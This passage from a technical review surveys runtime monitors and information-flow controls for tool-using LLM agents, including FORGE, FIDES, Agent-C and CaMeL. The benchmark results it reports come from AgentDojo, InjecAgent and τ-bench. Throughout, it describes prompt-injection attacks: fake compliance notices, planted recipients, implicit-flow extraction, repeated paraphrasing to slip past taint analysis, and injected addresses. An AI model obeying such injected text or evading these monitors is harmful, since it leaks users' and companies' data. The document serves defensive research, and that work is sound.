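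A company that wants this policy has to replace it with a safety property. It could require confirmation before payment. If confirmation can only come afterwards, the gate could refuse any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This doesn't guarantee that every payment is confirmed, but it leaves at most one unconfirmed.

### A daily cap, and policies with counters

A spending cap is a safety property that needs a counter. Suppose an agent may pay out at most $1,000 a day and proposes payments of $400, $500 and $200. The gate adds each proposed amount to the day's total and allows the payment only if the result is at most 1,000:

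| Proposed payment | Total if allowed | Decision | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | Allow | $400 |
| $500 | $900 | Allow | $900 |
| $200 | $1,100 | Block | $900 |

The blocked payment does not count towards the total, so the agent could still pay $100. The gate blocks any payment that would cross the limit, even if it is the most important of the day.

Ray's own example caps each recipient separately, with one counter per recipient per day, so payments of $400, $500 and $200 to three different people would all go through. As with the refund rule in Cedar, the date must come from a trusted source, or the agent could start a new counter at any time.

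Counter policies are easy to enforce but can be impossible to analyse in advance. A developer might want a tool that determines whether a policy can ever block anything, since a policy that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no tool can do this for every policy with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, with the policy first blocking when the program ends. The tool would therefore have to determine whether arbitrary programs stop, which no tool can do.

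The question becomes answerable when counters never decrease and the policy compares them only with fixed numbers. For the $1,000 cap, every total above 1,000 has the same consequences, so the tool needs to check only the totals from 0 to 1,000 and one value that stands for anything higher. If each recipient has a separate counter under the same rule, checking one recipient covers them all. The analysis needs an amount of memory that is polynomial in the size of the policy, but it may still take a long time.

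Spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending after revocation all fit these restrictions. A rule that total refunds may not exceed total sales does not fit them, because it compares two counters, but a gate could still enforce it by checking each call.

### Rules over a session's history

Most history rules for agents require calls to follow a sequence, prohibit a combination of calls, or set a budget. A shop might require an agent to identify the customer before opening an order, forbid it to both read confidential data and send email outside the company in the same run, and limit its total refunds. These are all safety properties, so a gate can enforce them if its history is complete.

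When agents work together, the history has to cover all of them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a bank whose advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a question to a trading agent, although an information barrier separates the two. As in the contract leak, neither agent exceeds its permissions. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

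### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines a shared history with narrowing delegation. In this design, the Agentic Principal Chain, a gateway outside the models holds the authority of everyone in the chain, from the user to the last sub-agent. Each scope has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted action types A, permitted data classes D, and prohibited combinations of action types X. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

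```
S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂,  A₁ ∩ A₂,  D₁ ∩ D₂,  X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

Each call in the chain can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. In the contract example, the orchestrator's X could contain the pair "read confidential file" and "send outside", which the worker inherits. Once the orchestrator has read the contract, the gateway blocks the worker from sending email outside, even though the worker never opened the file.

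Pairs have no order, so the gateway blocks some harmless sequences. If the orchestrator first emails a supplier about something else, the gateway then blocks it from reading the contract, although that sequence leaks nothing. For longer attacks, the gateway also supports ordered combinations, such as reading a file, writing its contents somewhere else and then sending an internal message.

Besides checking combinations, the gateway verifies the agent's identity, binds the request to the task, enforces budgets, requires approval for high-impact actions, and does not act if it cannot record the action. It also compares the action with a list of permitted resources and action types that the person starting the session declares in advance, a check Muruaga calls intent binding.

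Muruaga proves two theorems. The first concerns the blast radius, the set of resources that an agent at a given position could still affect. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if the score fits its remaining budget:

```
BR(pᵢ) = { r ∈ R(pᵢ) : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ) }

BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)
```

The second line is the theorem that no agent has a larger blast radius than the agent that delegated to it. The proof is by induction, like the one for DelegateGuard, but it also requires that every agent use the same damage scores and that whatever budget a parent has already used count against its sub-agent's budget. Suppose a parent with a budget of 0.8 has used 0.5. It can no longer reach a database with a score of 0.6, but a sub-agent with a fresh budget of 0.8 could.

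The second theorem, composition soundness, states that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It has four conditions:

- Every prohibited outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types.
- X contains such a pair for every prohibited outcome.
- The gateway checks actions one at a time.
- X does not change during the session.

The gateway prevents the outcome because the agents would have to complete a pair in X to produce it, and the gateway refuses whichever action comes second. The gateway has to check requests one at a time. Otherwise, two workers could request the reading and the sending at the same time, and each request would pass because the history would not yet include the other.

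The declared intent can also lift a prohibition. If a user authorises both reading confidential files and sending data outside, the gateway removes the prohibition on that pair of actions before the session starts. The theorem then covers only the remaining prohibitions, so a task that legitimately needs both actions loses this protection.

### What the chain blocked, and what it cost

On InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, the full list of prohibited pairs reduced successful data theft from 100% to zero. Attacks that caused harm directly still succeeded in 60.4% of cases, because many needed only one permitted action. InjecAgent fixes the calls in advance, so the zero theft rate is mainly evidence that the list covers the benchmark's thefts. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, data theft rose to 39.9%.

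In a separate AgentDojo test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, so the outcome did not depend on whether the model resisted the injection. Across 609 combinations of tasks and attacks, data theft fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting. Destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and attacks that manipulated records fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

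A further test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the drawback by measuring how many user tasks the agent completed while under attack. In one version, a simulated person approved actions that needed approval, while in the strict version the gateway refused them.

| AgentDojo setting | Tasks completed without the gateway | With simulated approval | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
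| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Overall, the agent completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks with simulated approval and 13.9 points fewer in the strict version. The smaller loss assumes a person who always answers correctly and promptly. In Muruaga's comparison, Progent, which checks individual calls, also stopped every attack, and the agent completed a similar number of tasks with it. AgentDojo therefore provides little evidence that rules using the session history work better than well-written rules for single calls.

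Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the system, and the gateway blocked 23. The remaining attack read the data in one session and sent it in another, a gap that AWS's session histories also have.

### Agent-C's rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of calls. A `Before` rule requires an earlier call, an `After` rule requires a later one, and a `Seq` rule requires two calls in sequence. The rules can also refer to data. For example, an agent may open an order only after looking up the customer who owns it.

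Before each tool call, Agent-C translates the rules, the history and the proposed call into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rules. If the solver finds none, or cannot decide within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. A solver failure can therefore block a permitted call, but it cannot let a forbidden one through.

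Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies so far, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows, where "complies" means that some permitted continuation exists. Under a rule that every opened file must later be closed, Agent-C always lets the agent open a file, because the agent could still close it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether any required calls are missing. If the file is still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error. The theorem about completed runs covers only those that end without an error. Agent-C thus detects the missing call but cannot guarantee that the agent makes it, as expected from Ray's theorem.

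The team tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and added 17 adversarial tasks for each. The figures for harm come from the adversarial tasks and those for utility from the ordinary ones:

| Model and setting | Harm without Agent-C | Harm with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 29.4% | 0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
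| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 11.8% | 0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 3.9% | 0% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 2.0% | 0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Utility rose with Agent-C and fell with the Agentic Principal Chain, but the two measures of utility differ. Kamath and colleagues count a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule, so unguarded agents get no credit for tasks they completed by breaking one. Agent-C also raises utility by having the model try again after a refusal. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

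### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested history rules on recorded runs without running an agent. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. The deletion rule, for example, is:

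```
□ ∀a. ( destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a) )
```

The symbol □ means "at every point in the run" and ◆ means "at some point so far". MonPoly, an established monitoring program, can check such formulas against a log.

The researchers used GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs and 483 recorded attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged by at least one rule |
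|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks, at the harmful final step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

The rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, which would be a serious problem if each flag blocked a call. In banking the rate was 79.2%, because ordinary banking tasks also move money. These figures only approximate false blocks, since nobody reran the agents to see whether they could still finish. The timing of a flag also matters. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and only at that call in another 17.7%.

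The rules performed this poorly largely because the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. In τ-bench, where users and agents converse, 52.5% of runs contain an approval before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench runs have no attack labels, so they cannot show how well the rules detect attacks.

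A more specific rule, which flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account's records, did better than the general rule about moving money. It cut flags on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, though detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But planting one line in text the agent read could make the attacker's account look familiar, and Kekatos and colleagues defeated the rule this way in 94% of the runs it had flagged. They fixed this by accepting only recipients found in the results of lookups the agent had made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rule flagged as many attacks as before.

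Replay also cannot show how agents respond to a refusal. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested this in simulated medical evacuations and supply missions (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026). The planner broke a rule in most missions without a monitor and in none with one, and four in five of the runs with a refusal still reached a compliant outcome. The customer-service agents in the review evidence did far worse, rarely completing tasks both safely and correctly under a monitor. How well agents recover probably depends on whether there is another permitted way to complete the task.

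### Forbidden combinations or permitted sequences

Muruaga's results support the objection that a list of forbidden combinations is never complete. The theorem requires a suitable pair for every prohibited outcome. The rules for AgentDojo's workspace scored 100% on Muruaga's measure of coverage, which counts only outcomes that the policy's author thought of. But the list lacked the pair "read" and "delete", so four attacks succeeded in deleting files.

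A policy can instead list the permitted sequences and refuse everything else. This is just as enforceable, because a security automaton can have transitions only for the listed steps. If the policy's author overlooks a sequence, the result is a false block that users report, rather than an unnoticed gap like DelegateGuard's unnecessary webhook.

Listing the permitted sequences is difficult because there are so many legitimate ones. Muruaga sorted the workspace tools into eight action types, which form 28 possible pairs but 32,768 possible sequences of five calls. An automaton can describe many sequences compactly, but someone still has to decide which steps may follow which. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent may take different routes through the same task, so a list based on past runs will block some good new ones. Such a list suits narrow, repetitive work such as refunds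 better than open-ended research.

Intent binding limits each session to declared resources and action types but leaves the order of actions mostly open. In the test with inserted attacks, it stopped every attempt to manipulate travel bookings without needing a forbidden pair. However, 14 of the 18 attacks that got through used an action type that the user's task also needed, and 12 of those 14 created calendar events. A list of permitted sequences would not stop these events if the user had asked for a calendar event at the same point in the task. To tell the two events apart, the monitor would need to track whether their details came from the user or from text that an attacker could have written.

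## Tracking what influenced a call

A monitor has to tell whether the details of a calendar event came from the user or from an attacker. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, recording how secret or trustworthy its source is. The label follows the data as agents copy, combine and rewrite it. DelegateGuard's proof assumed that an action's labels were correct, and label tracking is how to produce them.

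### Labels and the join rule

The standard theory is the lattice model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Labels have an order, written ⊑, and data may flow only to a place whose label is at least as restrictive as its own. For example, if the two labels are public and secret, then public ⊑ secret, so public data may enter a secret file but secret data may not enter a public one.

When an operation combines several inputs, its output gets their join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every input's label:

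```
label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)
```

Secrecy and integrity need separate labels. Secrecy rules limit where data may go, while integrity rules limit what data may influence. *SPA* (2026) traces the first kind to the Bell–LaPadula model and the second to the Biba model, both from early work on computer security. For integrity the order is trusted ⊑ untrusted, because anything that mixes in untrusted data becomes untrusted. A full label has both parts:

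| Data | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Public | Trusted |
| The company's internal price list | Secret | Trusted |
| A supplier's web page | Public | Untrusted |
| The contract with the other party's edits | Secret | Untrusted |
| A comparison of the price list and the web page | Secret | Untrusted |

The last row is the join of the second and third. Neither source alone is both secret and untrusted, but an agent that reads both holds confidential data and may follow a stranger's instructions.

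In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a secrecy label can also list everyone who may read the data. If Ana and Ben may read the contract, and Ben and Chloe may read the price list, only Ben may read a summary of both, so the join is the intersection of the two sets of readers. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written the data, and the join is then the union of the sets of writers.

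### Copied data and influenced choices

In an explicit flow, the data itself reaches the destination, perhaps translated or summarised, as when the worker paraphrases the contract in an email. In an implicit flow, the data affects a choice without appearing in the result. For example, an agent might contact an insurer only when a contract contains a liability clause. The message may contain nothing confidential, but anyone who knows how the agent behaves can infer the clause from the message being sent.

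Attackers can exploit implicit flows. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented personal records and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent writes nothing secret, but it refuses to delete the true records, which shows the attacker which ones they are. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack extracted 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent whose defence relied on a language model's judgement.

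In a conventional program, a tracker can follow a value from variable to variable and find each branch that depends on it. A language model has no such branches to inspect. It processes the user's request, the contract and earlier messages together, and any of them may affect any word of the output. Without further evidence, the only safe assumption is that everything in the model's context influenced everything it produced. Costa and colleagues therefore label each model response with the join of all the labels in its context.

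This covers the attacker's influence on the agent's choices, because the choice of tool gets the same label as the text. It protects secrecy less completely. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which does not cover what an observer can infer from which calls an agent makes and in what order. Preventing such inferences would require noninterference, a stronger property that would in practice forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent reads a secret.

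### FORGE's event graph

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teams of agents. Its system, FORGE, is a reference monitor that keeps a single graph of events across all the agents. An event is a message, a tool call or a tool result, and an arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. This record of possible influence is a form of provenance.

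The arrows follow a "happens before" relation like the causal past in Causal Past Logic, with tools added. A tool call happens before its result, and a result happens before anything that uses it. Two events with no chain of such steps between them are concurrent, even if a log lists one first. FORGE records the cautious assumption about language models in the graph by drawing an arrow to each message a model produces from every message in the history it received.

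In Causal Past Logic, each agent carries its own record of the information available to it, whereas FORGE sends all events to one service. The policy can then refer to a call's full ancestry across all the agents it passed through.

Policies are written as rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. A rule derives new facts from known ones, and it may be recursive, meaning that it refers to the fact it defines. This is the paper's main example, with "if" in place of Datalog's symbol:

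```
Tainted(e)    if  UntrustedInput(e)
Tainted(e)    if  DependsOn(e, d)  and  Tainted(d)

HasSecret(e)  if  SensitiveInput(e)
HasSecret(e)  if  DependsOn(e, d)  and  HasSecret(d)

Deny(a)       if  ExternalSend(a)  and  Tainted(a)  and  HasSecret(a)
```

The first four rules restate the join rule, since an event gets every mark that any of its inputs has. Recursion matters because nobody knows in advance how many agents a secret will pass through. Even with recursion, Datalog evaluation always ends with a single answer, in time polynomial in the number of recorded facts.

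When an agent attempts an action, FORGE does the following:

1. It holds the action and identifies the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event that leads to that message. Without this step, the engine might decide before learning that the agent had read the contract.
3. It collects facts about the tool and its arguments, about the caller's verified identity, and from the graph.
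4. It derives everything that follows from these facts under the policy.
5. If it derives a denial, it blocks the action and explains the reason to the agent. If it derives only a permission, it runs the action. If it derives neither, a default applies.

FORGE guarantees that no action the policy denies will run, provided two conditions hold. Complete mediation requires that every action be checked against the policy, and faithful observation requires that the recorded events, dependencies and identities be accurate. Recording a dependency that doesn't exist can only cause a false block, but missing a real one can hide a leak. If a worker saves the contract to a file and FORGE doesn't link that file to a later reading of it, FORGE will treat the text as unrelated to the contract. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps. Code that opens a raw network connection escapes mediation,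 and a function that starts several tasks at once may send messages before FORGE has recorded them.

sasylabs, in *Securing AI agents*, the FORGE developers' own account, explains how the system tries to meet the first condition. Developers do not write a check beside each tool, where a later addition could silently omit it. FORGE inserts the check at the common points through which an agent framework sends its tool calls and web requests.

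### The contract leak through the worker

The contract counts as both untrusted and sensitive, because it is confidential and the other party wrote part of it. The graph for the leak contains these events:

| Event | What happens | Direct inputs | Tainted | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | The user asks for a summary | None | No | No |
| v2 | The orchestrator calls the file tool | v1 | No | No |
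| v3 | The file tool returns the contract | v2 | Yes | Yes |
| v4 | The orchestrator sends the text to the worker | v1, v2, v3 | Yes | Yes |
| v5 | The worker tries to email an outside address | v4 | Yes | Yes |

The marks on v3 come from its source. Because v4 depends on v3, the second and fourth rules mark v4 as tainted and secret, and they mark v5 the same way because it depends on v4. The email is an external send, so the last rule denies it, even though the worker never opened the contract file. The rule would still deny the email if ten more agents stood between the worker and the orchestrator and each rewrote the text.

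The graph also lets FORGE allow some work that a rule over the session's history would block. If a second worker received only the user's request and a public product sheet, its email to a supplier does not depend on v3. FORGE allows that email even if another agent read the contract first.

But the rule applies only to text marked both secret and tainted. If the company had written the whole contract itself, the text would be secret but not tainted, and FORGE would let the worker email it to an outsider by mistake. Removing the taint condition would prevent this error, but it would also block every deliberate external email that draws on confidential data. The rule also doesn't cover cancelled tasks, which need a separate rule.

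Provenance can also establish that a required step took place. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to stop a coding agent from publishing code until a security scan had covered every edit. A scan counts for an edit only if the edit comes before it in the graph, so the agent cannot scan the code, change it, and then publish it without another scan.

### How FORGE performed

Palumbo and colleagues ran four main tests. The attack column shows successful attacks, except for MALADE, where it shows queries made without permission. Times are averages per run.

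| Test | Attacks or violations, without → with FORGE | Tasks completed, without → with FORGE | Time, without → with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by email | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 → 11.1 s |
| MALADE | 40 → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 → 67.3 s |
| τ²-Bench, airline | Not an attack test | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 → 70.7 s |
| τ²-Bench, shop | Not an attack test | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 → 63.6 s |
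| AgentDojo, provenance policy | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 → 7.7 s |
| AgentDojo, FIDES label policy | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | 5.9 → 10.2 s |

The data theft test used the rule above. A document contained a fake compliance notice that told the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor. GPT-4.1-mini obeyed the notice in all five runs, although its prompt forbade leaking data. With FORGE, it tried to send the email six times and failed each time. These results confirm that the mechanism works, but we can't estimate how often it would fail elsewhere from five runs of one attack on a small model.

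MALADE is a team of five kinds of agent that looks for evidence linking drugs to health outcomes. One kind needs a supervisor's approval before it queries a US government database of drug labels, and each new instance of that agent needs a new approval. FORGE blocked 40 queries, and each time the agent obtained approval and tried again. The refusal message named the tool to call, which probably explains why these agents recovered much more easily than the customer-service agents that rarely finished their tasks under a monitor.

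In τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark used for Agent-C, FORGE enforced business rules such as who may cancel a ticket. The higher completion rate came from runs in which the agent would otherwise have broken a rule. Success rose by 31.1 percentage points in the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked something, and stayed at 84.8% in the other 117. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81%.

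The checks typically took less than a millisecond in τ²-Bench. Much of the added time comes from the model calls that follow a refusal.

On AgentDojo, the least favourable test for utility, the provenance policy lowered the task completion rate by 21.2 percentage points. All AgentDojo runs in the table, including those without FORGE, used a prompt that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, which lowers attack success even without FORGE. The policy's 0.9% attack success rate includes blocked calls that the benchmark still scores as successes. Without these, the rate is 0.2%. In every remaining success, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer, so there was no tool call to check.

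### FIDES hides data from the model

The last row of the table refers to FIDES, a Microsoft research system that Costa and colleagues designed around two policies. The first lets a consequential call run only if both the choice of tool and the arguments are trusted. The second lets data leave only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers.

FORGE compares these policies on AgentDojo's standard agent. Once that agent reads an untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted and it can no longer make a consequential call. The provenance policy instead examines individual arguments, much as AgentCap does. It allows a payment if the user asked for one and named the recipient, even if the agent has since read an untrusted email.

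Some of FORGE's rules are very specific. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE uses the file listing to identify that file. It also compares all the listings the agent has obtained, because after one deletion the next-largest file becomes the largest, and an attacker could have it deleted too. These rules may fit the AgentDojo benchmark better than a company's own tools. Even in the benchmark, they missed one case, a hotel booking that should have respected the user's price limit.

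The comparison omits the main feature of FIDES, which keeps some tool results out of the model's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data under a variable name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the data, so its context stays trusted.

In the contract example, the orchestrator would receive a variable name such as `contract_text`. To get a summary, it would send the variable to a quarantined model, a second language model with no tools. The summary would go into another variable, which the orchestrator would pass to the user. The injected sentence could still spoil the summary, but it would never reach the model that chooses the calls. CaMeL, a related design, separates planning from untrusted data more completely.

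Sometimes the orchestrator needs to know something about the contents. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a type, such as yes or no, and includes the type in the label. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document because such an answer carries only one bit. An attacker who controls the document still controls that bit, so the question must be one where a false answer does little harm.

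Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policies fell for 152 attacks. With policies in force, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES fell for any, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. Completion rates without an attack show what the policies cost:

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
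|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovers much of the loss except in the travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure to 68%. However, the security result depends on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use.

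Microsoft has since put FIDES into its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a public bug report that tells an agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but marks the run as private, so it blocks the comment. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its results as trusted and public by default, so the omission weakens protection without causing false blocks that would reveal the mistake.

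### Label creep

Under the join rule, a context's label can rise but never fall. This can lead to label creep, in which restrictive labels gradually spread through a system until they block harmless work.

Agents that relay messages suffer most. Suppose a hub agent passes messages between specialists and remembers everything it handles:

| Message through the hub | Message's own label | Hub's label afterwards |
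|---|---|---|
| Meeting times, from the calendar agent | Public | Public |
| The contract, from the file agent to the formatter | Secret | Secret |
| A product sheet, from the catalogue agent to the supplier agent | Public | Secret |
| New meeting times, from the calendar agent | Public | Secret |

The hub needed the contract only to pass it on, but it is still labelled secret when it relays the product sheet, so the outgoing message gets the label public ⊔ secret, which is secret. The supplier agent becomes secret when it receives the message. A policy that keeps secrets inside the company then stops it from emailing the sheet, even though anyone can download the sheet from the company's website. If the file agent had sent the contract straight to the formatter, the hub would have stayed public and the email would have gone out.

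Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far such changes in layout can help. Their simulation represents a task as a random network of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and distributes the calls among agents. It uses no language model. Some calls introduce a secret label. Every agent keeps the join of all the labels it has received, and nothing removes a label. The researchers count the share of tool calls that introduce a secret label or run under one.

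Most comparisons used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. For systems of five agents, the researchers simulated ten million runs on each of ten layouts, including a star with a central hub, a ring, a hierarchy, and a mesh in which every agent can contact every other. They compared each layout with an ideal one that has direct links exactly where the task needs them.

- Layouts with more direct links had less label creep, with a rank correlation of −0.96 across nine layouts. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the star exceeded the ideal by about 5 percentage points, the hierarchy by 4 and the ring by 3. The mesh matched the ideal.
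- Spreading the work over more agents, from 5 up to 20, reduced label creep because each agent's memory held less. But a mesh of 5 agents has 10 links to monitor, and a mesh of 20 has 190.
- Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced label creep in every layout.

These results suggest avoiding hubs and keeping sensitive tools together. The effect sizes are less informative, because a real policy would block only some of the calls that run under a secret label, and real agents can restart with an empty context. Even the ideal layout did not prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

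### Releasing data on purpose

Declassification is a deliberate, authorised release of labelled data that the normal rules would block. If the user wants the company's outside lawyer to receive the contract summary, someone has to declassify it. Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity, and lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

A release rule can specify what data may leave, who may approve the release, and where in the system and when it may happen. Zhang's Agent libOS makes these limits strict by tying each release to one agent, one sink, the exact text and the versions of its sources, and allowing it only once. An injected instruction therefore cannot reuse the approval for a different document or recipient. The approval does not control what the lawyer does with the summary after receiving it.

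People tire of approving each release, so some systems automate the decision. Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share. When it must decide whether a text reveals a protected record, a separate language model compares the two without reading the attacker's conversation. In an attack that disguised extraction as work on a shared page, FlowSeal cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. Agents using it completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences.

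Attackers cannot use text to make FlowSeal skip the check, because conventional software triggers it. But a model still decides the verdict, and up to 3.3% of sensitive items leaked across all the tests. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so the results do not cover an attack like the one in the contract.

### Estimating influence instead of assuming it

Label creep would be much milder if a monitor could identify which parts of the context influenced a call. Costa and colleagues describe, but do not use, a method that finds the messages that seem to have influenced a response and has the model regenerate the response from those messages alone. The new response can safely carry fewer labels because the model generated it without the other messages. The selection still depended on the full context, though, so it could reveal a little about the messages left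 out.

Other methods keep the original response and estimate where it came from. *GIF* (2026) scores how strongly each labelled piece of text affected the output and gives the evidence to a language model, which allows or denies the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about its sources.

The most detailed test comes from Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log after a run has ended. It builds a graph of where data came from, including data that an agent stored in one session and retrieved in another. For each sensitive call, it looks for signs of influence in two stages:

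1. It searches the call's arguments for content from the untrusted source. It starts with a unique marker that it planted in the source, then looks for shared wording, and finally compares meanings, both for the whole document and for short passages.
2. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. A "no" indicates that the source influenced the choice.

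The second stage looks for implicit flows. In one example, a poisoned search result causes an agent to use a tool to send its research to an attacker's server. None of the attacker's instructions appear in the data sent, but the agent would not have chosen that tool without them.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. Untrusted data influenced a sensitive call in 200 of them, and NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows. Of the 13 it missed, ten had weakened through repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory, and in the other three the source had affected only the agent's choice. NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms, mostly where the output covered the same topic as the source without depending on it.

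The paper reports far worse results for FIDES, with 92 missed flows and 106 false alarms. The false alarms are plausible, since cautious labels flag any call that follows an untrusted source. The missed flows are weaker evidence about the original design. The tested version flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which suggests it failed to recognise their tools.

Cautious labels can cause many false blocks, but they miss no influence that passes through a recorded context if the sources are labeled correctly and the graph is complete. NeuroTaint estimates influence, so it has no such guarantee. It missed 6.5% of the flows in a fixed set of scenarios, and its errors matter more than that rate suggests because an attacker who knows the method can look for text that it misses, for example by having the agent paraphrase an instruction several times before acting on it. Removing a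 label because NeuroTaint found no influence would let the contract leak whenever the estimate was wrong.

NeuroTaint also has limited use because it audits a run only after the run ends, when a sent email cannot be recalled. Cai and colleagues therefore present it as an auditing tool. It can help an investigator find the document that caused a suspicious call or identify which cautious labels cause the most unnecessary blocks. A monitor that still relies on those labels decides what may run.

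## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

If an agent chooses all its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, nobody has to estimate whether that text influenced the choice. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison described one way to do this, the dual-LLM pattern. A planner, a language model that receives only the user's request and other trusted information, decides which calls to make. A quarantined model, like the one in FIDES, reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In FIDES, the planner still chooses one call at a time. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, in which the planner writes the whole program first.

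### CaMeL on the contract example

When the user asks for a summary of the contract, CaMeL's planner might write this program in a restricted form of Python:

```
contract = read_file("contract-17")
summary  = ask_quarantined("Summarise this contract", contract)
show_user(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the contract, gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `summary`. The planner receives neither the contract nor the summary. As in FIDES, the injected sentence can still corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the agent send an email, because the program contains no email call and nothing in the contract can add one. The agent makes only the calls in its plan, in an order the plan allows, a property called control-flow integrity.

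Control-flow integrity does not protect the data that the calls carry, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out. Suppose the user also wants the summary sent to the company's outside lawyer, whose address appears in the contract. The planner replaces the last line with two others:

```
address = ask_quarantined("Find our lawyer's email address", contract)
send_email(address, summary)
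```

The injected sentence can now make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The interpreter would then run the plan as written and send the summary to the attacker.

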